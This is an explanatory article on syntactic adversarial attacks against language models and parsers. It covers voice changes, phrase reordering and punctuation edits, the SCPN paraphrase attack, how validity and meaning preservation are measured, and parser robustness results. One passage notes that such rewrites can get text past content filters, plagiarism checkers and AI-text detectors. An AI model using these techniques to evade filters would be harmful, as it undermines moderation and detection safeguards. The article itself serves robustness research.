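# Syntactic alteration attacks on language models: word reordering, voice changes and punctuation edits

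## What is a syntactic alteration attack?

A syntactic alteration attack is an attempt to change a language model's answer by changing the grammar of a text without changing its meaning. The attacker moves a phrase, switches a sentence between active and passive voice, or edits the punctuation, and then checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If the correct answer is the same for both texts but the model gets only the original right, the edited text is an *adversarial example*.

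The idea of an adversarial attack came from image recognition. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an introduction that accompanies a software library for such attacks, gives the example of a pig photograph that a classifier labels an airliner after someone adds carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to notice. Edits to text can't be hidden this way, because two different sentences always look different. Researchers therefore need another standard for what counts as "the same input". For grammatical edits, the natural standard is *truth-conditional equivalence*, which means that the two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances.

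### One sentence, three edits

A *dependency parse* shows a sentence's grammar as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, its *head*, and labels each link. In "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday," the verb "rejected" is the root. "Committee" depends on it as subject and "proposal" as object. "Monday" also depends on it, as an *oblique*, a noun that depends on the verb but is neither its subject nor its object. Each "the" depends on its noun, and "on" depends on "Monday". These labels follow Universal Dependencies, an open project whose volunteers annotate grammar in more than 100 languages.

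According to Universal Dependencies' *Working Group on Core and Oblique Arguments and Adjuncts*, a writer makes an English clause passive by replacing the verb with an auxiliary and a participle, turning the object into the subject, and either dropping the old subject or moving it into a phrase with "by". For example, "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday" becomes "The proposal was rejected by the committee on Monday." Two labels change, since "proposal" is now a passive subject and "committee" an agent. The new words "was" and "by" also need their own links. But all seven original words keep their heads, and the committee still does the rejecting.

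The equivalence depends on the by-phrase. The short passive "The proposal was rejected on Monday" would be true even if the chair had rejected the proposal alone, so it is a weaker statement than the original. Some verbs allow no passive. For example, "John has a new car" can't become "A new car is had by John".

Moving the time phrase gives "On Monday the committee rejected the proposal." This changes the word order but no link or label in the dependency tree. The Universal Dependencies' *obl:tmod* guideline treats "Last night, I swam in the pool" the same way, with "night" depending on "swam" from the front of the sentence. A *constituency parse*, which groups words into nested phrases, does change, because "on Monday" moves from inside the verb phrase to outside it. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts this as an advantage of dependency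 trees, since a phrase-structure grammar needs a separate rule for each place where an adverbial can stand, while a dependency grammar needs one type of link.

The last edit adds a comma: "On Monday, the committee rejected the proposal." Under the Universal Dependencies' *punct* guideline, a punctuation mark that follows a dependent unit attaches to that unit, and nothing may depend on a punctuation mark. The comma therefore attaches to "Monday", and the dependencies between words do not change.

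| Version | "committee" | "proposal" | "Monday" | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | subject | object | oblique | nothing |
| Passive | agent | passive subject | oblique | "was", "by" |
| "On Monday" moved to the front | subject | object | oblique | nothing |
| The same, with a comma | subject | object | oblique | the comma |

The original sentence can also be read with "on Monday" modifying "proposal", which would make it a proposal about Monday, perhaps to hold a meeting then. The Universal Dependencies guideline for *obl* assigns that label to a phrase that modifies a verb and *nmod* to one that modifies a noun. Moving the phrase to the front removes the second reading. An edit can therefore preserve the meaning everyone took from the sentence and still make it easier for a person or a model to read, so some edits might raise accuracy.

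### Parsers and inference

A parser is a program that produces such trees. Many attack programs use one to find the phrase they will move, and a parser can also be the target of an attack. The usual measure of a dependency parser is the *labelled attachment score* (LAS), the share of words for which it finds both the right head and the right label. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, "Book me the flight through Houston", the parser gets four of six words right, for an LAS of two thirds. For one of the other two words, it finds the right head but the wrong label, so the *unlabelled* score, which ignores labels, is five sixths.

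The committee sentence gives similar numbers. A parser that attaches "Monday" to "proposal" gets six of seven words right, an LAS of 86%. One that labels "proposal" as an ordinary subject in the passive version gets eight of nine right, or 89%. The second error reverses who did what to whom, but it lowers LAS no more than attaching "the" to the wrong word would, so a small drop in LAS can hide a serious misreading.

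*Natural language inference* (NLI) tests more directly whether a system has preserved the meaning. The system receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. "The committee rejected something" follows from the committee sentence, "The committee accepted the proposal on Monday" contradicts it, and "The proposal was expensive" does neither. The correct answers are the same for all four versions of the premise, so any change in a model's answer after the edit is a fault in the model.

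### The definition in symbols

Suppose a model f gives the correct answer y for a text x, so that f(x) = y. Let T(x) be the set of texts that grammatical edits can produce from x without changing its meaning. An attack is a search of T(x) for an adversarial example, which is a text x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y. If T(x) contains no such text, the model is robust on x, at least against these edits.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack more generally, by a goal it must reach and a list of constraints the edited text must satisfy. The goal may be any wrong answer (an *untargeted* attack) or one particular wrong answer (a *targeted* one). The constraints may concern meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, or whether a reader would suspect tampering. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*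 (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack as a combination of a goal, constraints, permitted transformations and a search method.

For grammatical edits, the search is often trivial because there are few versions to try. The committee sentence can be active or passive, and its time phrase can go at the end, at the front without a comma, or at the front with one. That makes six versions including the original, so an attacker can try the other five. A text with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million, so a synonym attack needs a more efficient search than trying them all.

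The definition also assumes that y is still the correct answer for x′. This is usually true when the meaning is preserved. Morris and colleagues give the counterexample of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Similarly, if a classifier had to detect the passive voice, changing a sentence from active to passive would change its correct label.

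Deciding what belongs in T(x) is a bigger difficulty. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the edits made by TextFooler, a well-known synonym attack, preserved the text's meaning. The average was 3.28, below the 4 that stood for "agree". When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Much of the models' apparent weakness had come from edits that people would not have accepted. That result concerns synonyms, but it is a reason to check the *validity* of any attack, including grammatical ones. An attack's validity is the share of its edited texts that people would still give the original label.

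### Typos, synonyms and grammar

Most published attacks on text alter single characters or words. Roth and colleagues illustrate them with a film review, "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!" A character-level attack changes "fantastic" to "f4ntastic", and a word-level attack replaces "movie" with "film". Both leave the sentence structure unchanged. A syntactic alteration instead rearranges the structure and keeps the content words.

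*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) notes that spell-checkers easily detect character edits. They don't detect a well-formed passive, because its words are spelled correctly. Grammatical edits are also less likely than synonyms to change the meaning of a sentence, since few pairs of words mean exactly the same thing in every context. But a sentence can only be made passive, or have a phrase moved to the front, if it has the right grammatical structure.

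Surveys usually classify restructured sentences as "sentence-level" attacks, which *DA^3* (2023) describes as inserting or rewriting whole sentences while preserving the meaning. This category includes free paraphrases, such as those produced by the 2018 paraphrase network SCPN. Free paraphrase changes both words and grammar, so a model's failure on a paraphrase does not by itself show that the change in grammar caused it.

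### What an attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. *Gray-box* attacks lie in between. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

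White-box access lets an attacker compute gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would grow if each part of the input changed slightly. Roth and colleagues explain that one backward pass is then enough to rank all the candidate edits. The estimate assumes that the error grows almost linearly near the original input. That assumption may be tolerable for a single swapped word, but it is probably poor for a change to the passive voice, which moves nearly every word in the sentence.

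Black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they can see. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) separates *score-based* attacks, which use the model's confidence in each answer, from *decision-based* attacks, which use only the top answer. With scores, an attacker can see partial progress. If putting a sentence in the passive voice lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 60% without changing its answer, the attacker can keep that change and try moving a phrase as well. An attacker who sees only the top answer learns only whether it changed. This hardly matters for a sentence with five possible rewrites, since trying them all takes five queries.

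Content filters are the obvious target. Someone whose post is blocked can reword it and post again, and whether the new version appears reveals the filter's label, which is all the feedback a decision-based attack needs. Spam filters were among the earliest targets, and NIST traces adversarial examples against them to 2004. Morris and colleagues mention a student who wants to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker while keeping it grammatical. Detectors of AI-written text are a newer target. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition between such detectors, the hardest edits to withstand were look-alike characters from other alphabets (49.2%), paraphrases (60.6%) and synonyms (61.3%).

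Attackers have little reason to limit themselves to grammar. A spammer who can also swap words and disguise letters will do so. Restricting the edits to grammar makes more sense for a researcher who wants to know whether a model's answers depend on sentence structure, and this is the more common use in practice. Such a *robustness test* has no attacker, and often the researcher doesn't search for edits that fool the model, but rewrites every question in a benchmark once and compares the scores. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 models in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell by 1.64 percentage points after grammatical edits and by 7.72 after synonym swaps.

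### Average-case drop and worst-case accuracy

A robustness test usually measures the *average-case drop*, which is how much accuracy falls when each input is replaced with a single edited version that was not chosen to fool the model. An attack instead measures *worst-case accuracy*, the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly in every edited version tried.

Suppose a model answers every question correctly, each question has ten rewrites, and each rewrite independently has a 5% chance of flipping the answer. Average-case accuracy, measured with one rewrite per question, is 95%. An attacker who can try all ten of the same rewrites needs only one to succeed. The chance that a question survives all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so worst-case accuracy is about 60%. This figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. Five rewrites would flip 23% of the questions, and twenty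 would flip 64%.

Real flips are not independent. A question the model answers with low confidence is likely to flip under several rewrites, while one it answers with high confidence may flip under none. If ten rewrites each flipped 5% of questions, worst-case accuracy would be 95% if they all flipped the same questions and 50% if each flipped different ones. The average-case drop therefore does not determine worst-case accuracy, and measuring it requires testing several rewrites of each question.

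Attack studies report results as a success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack flips, or as accuracy after attack, the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly. TextAttack's worked example uses character edits to attack an LSTM, a type of neural network that predates today's large models. Before the attack, the model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly, or 78.5%. The attack flipped 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 reviews correctly classified, an accuracy after attack of 14.5%. Accuracy after attack may overstate how robust the model is, because a search can miss edits that would have worked.

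An average-case drop in accuracy can also understate how many answers change, because wrong answers that become right partly cancel out right answers that become wrong. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) includes a test on 1,000 fill-in-the-blank questions, with edits such as voice changes and reordered phrases. The unmodified model's accuracy fell by just under 4 points, from 76.21% to 72.34%, but it changed its answer on 8.1% of the questions.

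## How are restructured sentences produced, and how is their meaning checked?

A robustness test may need thousands of rewritten sentences, so researchers use programs to produce them. The simplest programs apply hand-written rules to a parse, with one rule for each kind of edit. SCPN, a neural network from 2018, could aim for many different grammatical patterns, and general language models now rewrite sentences on request. The more general methods give less assurance that the meaning stays the same, and all the available checks on meaning are incomplete.

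### Rules over a parse

Switching a sentence to the passive is a typical job for hand-written rules, and *AandP* (2020), a converter written in the programming language Prolog, does it with three. A program that starts from a dependency parse has a little more to do. For "Mary buys a car", it would go through these steps:

1. Find a verb with both a subject and an object. Here the verb is "buys", the subject "Mary" and the object "car".
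2. Collect everything that depends on each noun, so that "a" moves along with "car".
3. Put the object phrase before the verb, and the subject phrase after it with "by" in front. Pronouns change form, so "she" becomes "by her".
4. Turn the verb into its past participle and add a form of "be" that has the old verb's tense and agrees with the new subject. "Buys" becomes "is bought", or "are bought" if Mary buys several cars.
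5. Leave time phrases and other dependents where they were, and correct the capital letters.

The result is "A car is bought by Mary." The pair comes from *Knowledge Authoring with Factual English* (2022), which describes a system for entering facts in ordinary English. It converts passive sentences to active ones, the reverse of this example, so that both versions yield the same fact. The system recognises a passive by the label on the auxiliary verb, but the parse doesn't show which by-phrase names the agent, so it makes one active version for each. "The proposal was rejected by the committee by Monday" would therefore yield both "The committee rejected the proposal by Monday" and "Monday rejected the proposal by the committee."

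Converting active sentences to passive has its own failures, one of which comes from the parser. If the parse tree wrongly attaches "on Monday" to "proposal", step 2 correctly applies its rule and moves the two together, but this produces "The proposal on Monday was rejected by the committee", which suggests a proposal about Monday.

Some verbs also don't work in the passive, even when they seem to have an object. "The journey lasted three days" is fine, but nobody says "Three days were lasted by the journey." *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) measures this with the *passive drop*, which is how much less acceptable a verb's passive sentences are than its active ones. The drop was high for "lasted", "resembled" and "cost", and intermediate for "took" and "required", so a list of forbidden verbs needs a fairly arbitrary cut-off. Language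 models could help here, because the drops computed from five models' sentence scores correlated with the human ones at 0.91. However, the active test sentence about the journey appeared word for word in the models' training data, which would have exaggerated the drop for that item.

A faulty rule can also produce a grammatical sentence with the wrong meaning. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) lists test pairs that are equivalent, such as "Jeremy missed the game" and "The game was missed by Jeremy", and pairs that are not, such as "Sara took the castle" and "Sara was taken by the castle". The meaning changes in the second pair because the verb became passive but the nouns stayed in place. Even a correct swap can shift the meaning when the sentence contains words like "every" and "one". "Every member read one report" allows each member a different report, while "One report was read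 by every member" most naturally describes a single report.

### What the rule libraries contain

Two large open-source collections of text edits appeared in 2021, and neither includes a rule named for changing the voice. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 general edits and 60 for particular tasks. Most of the edits it classes as syntactic replace a word with another of the same category or add material. For example, "He loves NLP" becomes "He, who was born in China, loves NLP." This leaves the original grammar intact but adds a new fact, so it isn't a syntactic alteration in the sense used here. One edit only moves a phrase, turning "Heig, born in Shanghai, was graduated from Fudan University" into "Born in Shanghai, Heig was graduated from Fudan University", but it works only on data for extracting relations between named entities. The library can also add or remove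 punctuation.

*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) collects 117 edits contributed by researchers. One uses a semantic role labeller, a program that marks which phrases give the time, place, companion and so on, and swaps phrases by fixed rules. It changes "Alex left for Delhi with his wife at 5 pm" to "Alex left for Delhi at 5 pm with his wife." Another turns statements into yes-no questions by moving or adding auxiliary verbs. A third produces the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have." *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies the Yoda rule to make statements look unlike the models' training text, since this order is valid but rare in English.

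Neither library requires a restructured sentence to be true under exactly the same conditions as the original. Dhole and colleagues accept what linguists call quasi-paraphrases, which mean roughly the same thing. The fill-in-the-blank test in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* likewise includes inserted relative clauses among its meaning-preserving edits. That test keeps the correct answer fixed, which is enough for a robustness test as long as the added clause is irrelevant to the question.

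Grammar also gets little coverage in the libraries' own experiments. Dhole and colleagues reported results on a film-review classifier for 30 edits tagged as lexical, two as word order and one as syntactic. The syntactic edit lowered accuracy by 8 points on film reviews and 15 points on an inference task, while the two word-order edits lowered it by an average of 1.5 and 2 points. One or two edits are too few to represent a category.

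### SCPN: learning to restructure

Rules handle only the patterns someone has written down. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network, SCPN, that takes a sentence and a target grammatical form and generates a paraphrase in that form.

Training it required millions of sentence pairs with the same meaning but different grammar, and no such collection existed. The researchers created one by *back-translation*. They took a large corpus of English sentences paired with Czech translations and used a translation system to turn the Czech back into English, which often differed from the original in wording or structure. This produced over 50 million pairs. They then ran a constituency parser on both sentences in each pair to show how the grammar had changed, without hand labelling.

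Each training pair consists of an original sentence s₁ and its back-translation s₂, with parses p₁ and p₂. The network receives s₁ and p₂, which gives the grammatical structure of the paraphrase, and learns to produce s₂. The training data also includes each pair in reverse, with s₂ and p₁ as input and s₁ as the target.

Few users would want to write out a full parse, so the researchers let them specify a *template*, the top two levels of the parse tree. The template for "She drove home." is a sentence (S) made of a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP). The template for a sentence that opens with a prepositional phrase (PP) is (S(PP)(,)(NP)(VP)). Applying this template turned the review "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labeled the original review correctly but misclassified the reordered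 one.

In early experiments with templates alone, the network's output failed to preserve the input's meaning and was often short and formulaic, apparently because the network relied on the full parse to determine the output's length and clause order. Iyyer and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the *parse generator*, to predict a full target parse from p₁ and a template. The paraphrase network then works from that parse.

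Both networks are LSTMs of the encoder-decoder type, in which one part reads the input and another writes the output one piece at a time. At each step t the decoder of the paraphrase network computes a new internal state:

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

Here w_{t−1} represents the previous output word, a_t is a weighted average over the encoded input sentence, and z_t is a weighted average over the encoded target parse. The first two are standard, while z_t provides control over the grammar. A written-out parse can run to hundreds of symbols, too many to fit in one fixed vector, so the decoder recomputes the weights at every step and can give the most weight to the part of the tree it is filling in.

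Not every template suits every sentence, so Iyyer and colleagues filtered the outputs of the 20 most frequent templates. They discarded any output that scored below 0.5 for overlap of short word sequences with the input, or below 0.7 for similarity to the input based on sentence embeddings. They chose both thresholds after looking at examples.

Even after this filtering, many outputs were poor. Three crowdworkers rated each of 100 paraphrases made from templates. In 62.3% of the ratings the output was a grammatical paraphrase, in 19.3% an ungrammatical one, and in 18.3% no paraphrase at all. Plain back-translation did about as well, at 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. The parse generator matched its template 99.9% of the time, but the sentences written from its parses matched 51.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for back-translation without any control.

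Some restructured sentences lose the original meaning. An ill-suited template turned "with the help of captain picard, the borg will be prepared for everything" into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything". In a film review, the network dropped the words "moody" and "heartbreaking" from the start of the sentence. The classifier then gave a different answer, but the rewritten review also had less content than the original.

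### SCPN as an attack

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two classifiers. One classified film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The other did natural language inference on SICK, a dataset of short, simple sentence pairs, and the attack rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. For each item, SCPN used ten randomly chosen templates, while the comparison method used the ten most probable back-translations. To measure validity, three workers labelled each of 100 successful adversarial examples per method and task.

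| Task and method | Items broken | Validity | Items broken after retraining | Test accuracy before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% | 83.1%, 83.0% |
| SST, back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% | 83.1%, 82.3% |
| SICK, SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% | 82.1%, 82.7% |
| SICK, back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% | 82.1%, 82.0% |

An item counted as broken if the classifier was right on the original but wrong on at least one of the paraphrases. The figures therefore give the worst case over up to ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a flip rate of roughly 6% per paraphrase would be enough to break 41.8% of the items, so the drop on an average paraphrase was probably much smaller.

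Some items also broke only because the paraphrase was invalid. Multiplying the share of items broken by the share of paraphrases that were valid suggests that SCPN found real errors on about 32% of SST items and 26% of SICK items, compared with 14% and 17% for back-translation. This estimate is rough because an item with one invalid paraphrase may also have a valid one that fools the classifier. SCPN still leads after this correction, but by less on SICK, where the sentences are simple and back-translation was slightly more faithful.

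This is partial evidence that the classifiers were sensitive to grammar. SCPN also changes words, in one example turning an "excellent burglar" into a "great thief". But back-translations, which differed from their originals mainly in vocabulary, broke about half as many SST items as SCPN did with the same number of attempts. Without the target parse in its input, SCPN kept the input's template 38.6% of the time and mostly made small word substitutions. The extra breakage therefore probably comes from restructuring, with some contribution from lost content.

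Retraining on SCPN's paraphrases cut breakage by about a quarter on SST and two fifths on SICK, with no meaningful loss of test accuracy. But the training paraphrases came from the same templates as the attack, and Iyyer and colleagues caution that the result shows robustness only to those templates. The attacked models were bidirectional LSTMs of a 2015 design, trained on small datasets, so their breakage rates are not estimates for any model in use today.

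### What replaced SCPN

SCPN's main weakness was that someone had to choose a template without knowing whether it suited the sentence. A 2020 system by Goyal and Durrett, which Dhole and colleagues include in their library as SOW-REAP, starts from the sentence instead. It first lists several feasible reorderings of the input, then writes a paraphrase for each. Goyal and Durrett trained it on the same back-translated corpus, which Dhole and colleagues call "a bit noisy", and it accepts only one sentence at a time.

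Later paraphrasers in the library adapt pretrained language models. One of them, ProtAugment, can prevent the output from repeating any two-word sequence from the input. This forces a change of structure without parsing the sentence, but the user can't choose the new structure.

By 2026, researchers were using large language models to rewrite sentences, sometimes with a parser to guide them. Kostić and colleagues used a two-stage pipeline of this kind to produce passives and other restructured questions. The service *perturber* (2026) offers such rewriting ready-made, with separate settings for new vocabulary, simpler language, a different register and free paraphrase. According to its documentation, free paraphrase is a confounded test because it can also make a question easier to answer.

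### Asking people

The most direct way to check a rewritten text is to ask people about it, but what this measures depends on the question. Iyyer and colleagues asked for the label, which tests validity, or whether the paraphrase keeps the original label. A paraphrase can lose half its content and still keep its label, so a validity of 77% doesn't mean that 77% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

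To check whether an edit preserves meaning, Morris and colleagues advise against asking people how "similar" the two texts are, because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ, even if one of those words reverses the meaning. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning. GeneticAttack, a synonym attack whose creators had presented its edits as meaning-preserving, scored 2.70 out of 5, below the midpoint. For grammatical edits, asking about similarity could lead people to rate a faithful passive too low, because it looks quite different from the active version.

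A third possible check is whether the text reads naturally, but this can completely miss a change of meaning. Gui and colleagues had native speakers rate about 50,000 texts for plausibility and grammaticality on five-point scales. Inserting a relative clause raised the average plausibility from 3.37 to 3.40. In restaurant reviews, replacing words with their antonyms lowered it only from 4.09 to 4.03. The ratings were meant to show only that the edited texts were acceptable English, which they did.

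People also disagree about the sentiment of unedited texts. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers 50 original reviews. Of the answers, 86% matched the official sentiment, 6% gave the opposite and 7% were "cannot tell". If the same holds for film reviews, an attack that always preserved meaning would score a validity of about 86%, which makes SCPN's 77.1% on SST look better than it does against 100%.

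Xu and colleagues then tested three word-substitution attacks on short Yelp reviews. When the attacks were strong enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy to between 70% and 80%, workers' answers matched the original sentiment 69% of the time for TextFooler, 57% for HotFlip and 33% for TYC. The researchers concluded that such attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the review's sentiment, so that the classifier's correct new answer counts as an error.

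Any attack that searches for changed answers also selects for changed meanings. Suppose a rule rewrites 100 sentences and alters the correct answer in five of them. A good model will change its answer on those five. If it also wrongly changes its answer on five of the other 95, the attack will produce ten apparent adversarial examples, half of them invalid, even though 95% of the rewrites were faithful. Validity therefore has to be measured on the apparently successful attacks. Iyyer and colleagues measured it that way, and Xu and colleagues computed their overlap and fluency scores only on successful attacks, since failed attempts that change little would inflate the results.

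### Similarity scores

People are too slow and expensive to check every candidate during an attack, so most attacks use an automatic score. The scores that take the least computation count shared word sequences. The usual example is BLEU, a measure from machine translation, which does badly here. At the weaker of the two attack strengths that people rated, HotFlip's edited reviews had a BLEU score above 92 out of 100 on the same classifier, yet workers called 69% of them bad paraphrases.

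Overlap is even less suitable for grammatical edits. "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday" contains six two-word sequences. The passive version, "The proposal was rejected by the committee on Monday", keeps the meaning but shares only three of them. "The committee accepted the proposal on Monday" shares four, so by this count the contradiction is closer to the original than the paraphrase.

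Most attacks now check meaning with *sentence embeddings*. A network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Morris and colleagues report that these scores agree with human judgments better than overlap does, and Xu and colleagues found that they broadly matched their workers' answers about meaning. However, the scores are unreliable on individual texts. Xu and colleagues noticed that DeepFool, an attack that produced incoherent sentences, sometimes got good similarity scores. Against one classifier, its average score was 68.8, compared with 67.3 for HotFlip.

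Whether an embedding registers word order depends on how the encoder works. The simplest kind averages the vectors of the individual words:

e(s) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n) / n

Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so "The committee rejected the proposal" and "The proposal rejected the committee" get the same vector and a cosine similarity of 1. The faithful passive, "The proposal was rejected by the committee", adds "was" and "by", which shift the average slightly, so it will normally score lower than the sentence with the roles reversed.

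SCPN's similarity filter was nearly insensitive to word order. It averaged vectors for words and three-letter sequences, so reordering whole words could change at most the letter sequences at their edges. The filter could catch a paraphrase that had lost important words, but could hardly catch one that had swapped subject and object. Such swaps are easy to make. Dhole and colleagues include a rule that makes them to produce pairs with similar wording and different meanings for work on similarity models, and the PAWS dataset contains many pairs of this type.

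More recent encoders process the words in context, so the two committee sentences get different vectors. A similarity check catches the change only if the difference is large enough to push their similarity below the threshold. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set thresholds of 0.98 for whole sentences and 0.9 for each pair of swapped words, where TextFooler had used 0.5 for words. But they set these values on synonym substitutions. A faithful passive might score below 0.98 and a reversed sentence above it, and finding out would require new ratings on restructured sentences. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) concludes that cosine need not be the right measure for such vectors.

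Another reason not to carry these thresholds over is that the sentence score was the weaker of two checks. When Morris and colleagues removed one constraint at a time from their strict attack on long film reviews, its success rate rose from 13.9% to 45.0% without the sentence score, and to 87.1% without the word score. The word score compares individual words that have been swapped, and a purely grammatical edit swaps no content words, so only the sentence score is left to check it.

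The choice of threshold can also decide which attack looks stronger. In its original evaluation, TextFooler had a higher success rate than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% with loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones. TextFooler's reported advantage had come from accepting worse edits. Success rates for grammatical attacks are comparable only under the same conditions, and studies of different tools rarely use the same conditions.

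### Grammar and fluency checks

A grammar checker can remove sentences that a rule or a network has garbled. LanguageTool, an open-source program, combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. Morris and colleagues found that it detected more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many of the errors were of a kind that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". LanguageTool has trouble with some datasets that come in lower case with the punctuation split off, as SST and similar collections of film reviews often do.

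A grammar checker cannot catch a grammatical sentence with the wrong meaning, such as "Sara was taken by the castle". In the experiment with one constraint removed, dropping the grammar check raised the attack's success rate only from 13.9% to 15.0%, so the check had been blocking few edits that the other checks allowed.

Trained models of acceptability can fail in stranger ways. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, and it rated word salad as very acceptable. They switched to the probability that a language model, XLNet, assigns to the sentence s:

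score(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

The denominator grows with the sentence's length |s| to offset the lower probability of longer sentences. The drop in this score from the original to the edited text agreed well with people's ratings of fluency. But the score is biased against unusual grammatical edits. Yoda's word order is valid English but very improbable, so a strict limit on the score would discard the unusual structures that are most useful for testing grammar. The score is better suited to finding passives that are improbable because they are ungrammatical, such as "Three days were lasted by the journey".

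Researchers can now also use a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The documentation of *perturber* includes pairs in which rewording changed a model's answer from right to wrong, and a separate model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated every pair as equivalent in meaning. Unlike an averaged embedding, such a judge can in principle recognise that "The committee rejected the proposal" and "The proposal rejected the committee" differ. But because the judge is also a language model, it may share the sensitivity to grammatical form that the test is meant to measure. Having people rate a sample of the pairs that changed the answer would show how far to trust the judge.

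## What do these edits do to syntactic parsers?

An edit that preserves meaning should not change a classifier's answer, but it usually changes the correct parse. When "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday" becomes passive, "proposal" changes from an object to a passive subject, and a parser that still labels it an object is wrong. The condition f(x′) ≠ y therefore no longer identifies an error, because x′ has a different correct tree, which someone has to supply.

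Replacing words causes the same problem. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of changing "I am a writer" to "I fire a writer". Under Universal Dependencies, "writer" is the root of the first sentence and "fire" is the root of the second. An attack that compared the parser's output for the second sentence with the first sentence's tree would count a correct parse as a successful attack.

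Even people may not know how to analyze an edited sentence. *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether "eat" in "the melon was eaten" is transitive, since the melon is what someone ate, or intransitive, since "melon" is the subject.

Researchers have mostly chosen edits whose effect on the correct parse tree they can work out in advance. Han and colleagues instead use the output of other parsers as a substitute for the correct tree.

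### Editing only the punctuation

No word depends on a punctuation mark, so adding or deleting one does not change the links between words. In *Nightmare at test time*, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) used this fact to test five English parsers on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of sentences with hand-made parses. In the annotation scheme they used, a full stop attaches to the root of the sentence, and a comma attaches either to the root or to the word on its left.

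They first removed the punctuation. Then, starting again from the original text, they inserted extra commas and dots at random, each with a fixed probability at every word. They excluded punctuation from the labelled attachment scores (LAS, in %), so all the scores cover the same words. In the table, a rate of 0.1 means a probability of 0.1 for each kind of mark.

| Parser | Original | No punctuation | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 |
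|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUParser (neural) | 91.8 | 86.9 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 79.4 |
| KGraphs (neural) | 91.0 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 77.9 |
| Stanford (neural, projective) | 87.0 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 77.2 | 68.8 |
| MaltParser (projective) | 85.8 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 75.7 | 67.5 |
| TurboParser | 89.4 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.1 | 80.2 |
| UUParser trained without punctuation | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

Removing the punctuation lowered every parser's score by 4 to 5.5 points. Inserting extra punctuation at the highest rate lowered scores much more, but that rate adds about one mark for every five words, and hardly anyone writes like that. The lowest rate adds one mark per fifty words, which is closer to ordinary carelessness, and it lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Commas mostly lowered scores more than dots did. With commas inserted at a rate of 0.05 and dots at 0.01, UUParser scored 86.7%,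 while with the rates reversed it scored 88.6%. Three of the other four parsers showed the same pattern, and for the Stanford parser the two marks were about equally harmful.

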